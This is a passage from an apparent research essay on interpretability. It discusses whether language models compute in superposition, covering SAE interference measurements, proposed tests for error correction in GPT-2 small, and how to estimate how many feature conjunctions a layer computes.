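Borobia and colleagues examined how models arrange stored features, using 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 MLP output matrices. In all 40, even the best linear readout had more interference between directions than in a random code of the same shape. The average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of one model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect what models learn rather than how SAEs train. Unlike the random constructions, trained models apparently do not spread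 features out evenly. But atoms are only estimates of the stored features, and the result does not directly show how neurons compute new ones.

### Do language models correct errors?

At least in the construction that Hänni and colleagues propose, a network that repeatedly computes with superposed features needs to remove errors before they build up. Linsefors thinks such correction is probably not worth doing in a real transformer. The earlier finding that small changes to an activation hardly affect GPT-2 small is only weak evidence for correction, since a change may also have little effect because nothing later in the network depends on the direction of the change.

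A network that corrects each feature separately would show a more specific pattern. Suppose a network stores 100,000 features along random directions of length 1 in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and it removes any error below 1/3 in each feature's reading. Moving the activation along one feature's direction would start to affect the output at a distance of about 1/3. Moving it in a random direction typically changes a feature's reading by about 1/28 of the distance, and even the most affected of the 100,000 features would not reach the threshold until a distance of about 2. Without correction or other thresholds, the effect would grow steadily from the start in both cases.

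An ordinary AND neuron can produce a similar plateau. If x₂ is absent, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ stays at 0 while x₁ rises from 0 to 1. A better test is therefore to weaken a feature that is already present. If both inputs are 1 and we lower x₁ to 0.8, an AND neuron without correction outputs 0.8, while a network that corrects errors would restore the value to 1.

Even a clear result would mainly be evidence about how features are stored. Superposition in the residual stream causes errors whether or not conjunctions share neurons, so correcting those errors could also help a network with a dedicated neuron for every conjunction.

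### The missing count

These studies did not measure how many new features a layer computes, so they cannot settle whether the layer computes in superposition. Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap, and Tigges and colleagues investigate what a chosen neuron does, and Arora and colleagues look for the neurons that a chosen behavior needs. Even if each neuron has one clear function, a later layer might obtain many further features from combinations of neurons. Nanda raises a similar worry in Hindustan Times, giving the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could take on a sinister role when it fires together with one for socks.

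Probes can find such combinations, as they did for XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. But to count the ones the model uses, we would have to remove the interaction δ for each pair of features in turn.

Testing randomly chosen pairs would take a very large sample. Suppose a layer with 14,336 neurons receives 100,000 features, which form about five billion pairs. The layer would compute in superposition if it computed and used the conjunctions of 14,337 pairs, or about one in 350,000. A test of 10,000 random pairs would probably find none of these. Starting with pairs of features that often occur together in text would be more efficient, since computing their conjunctions helps a model more.
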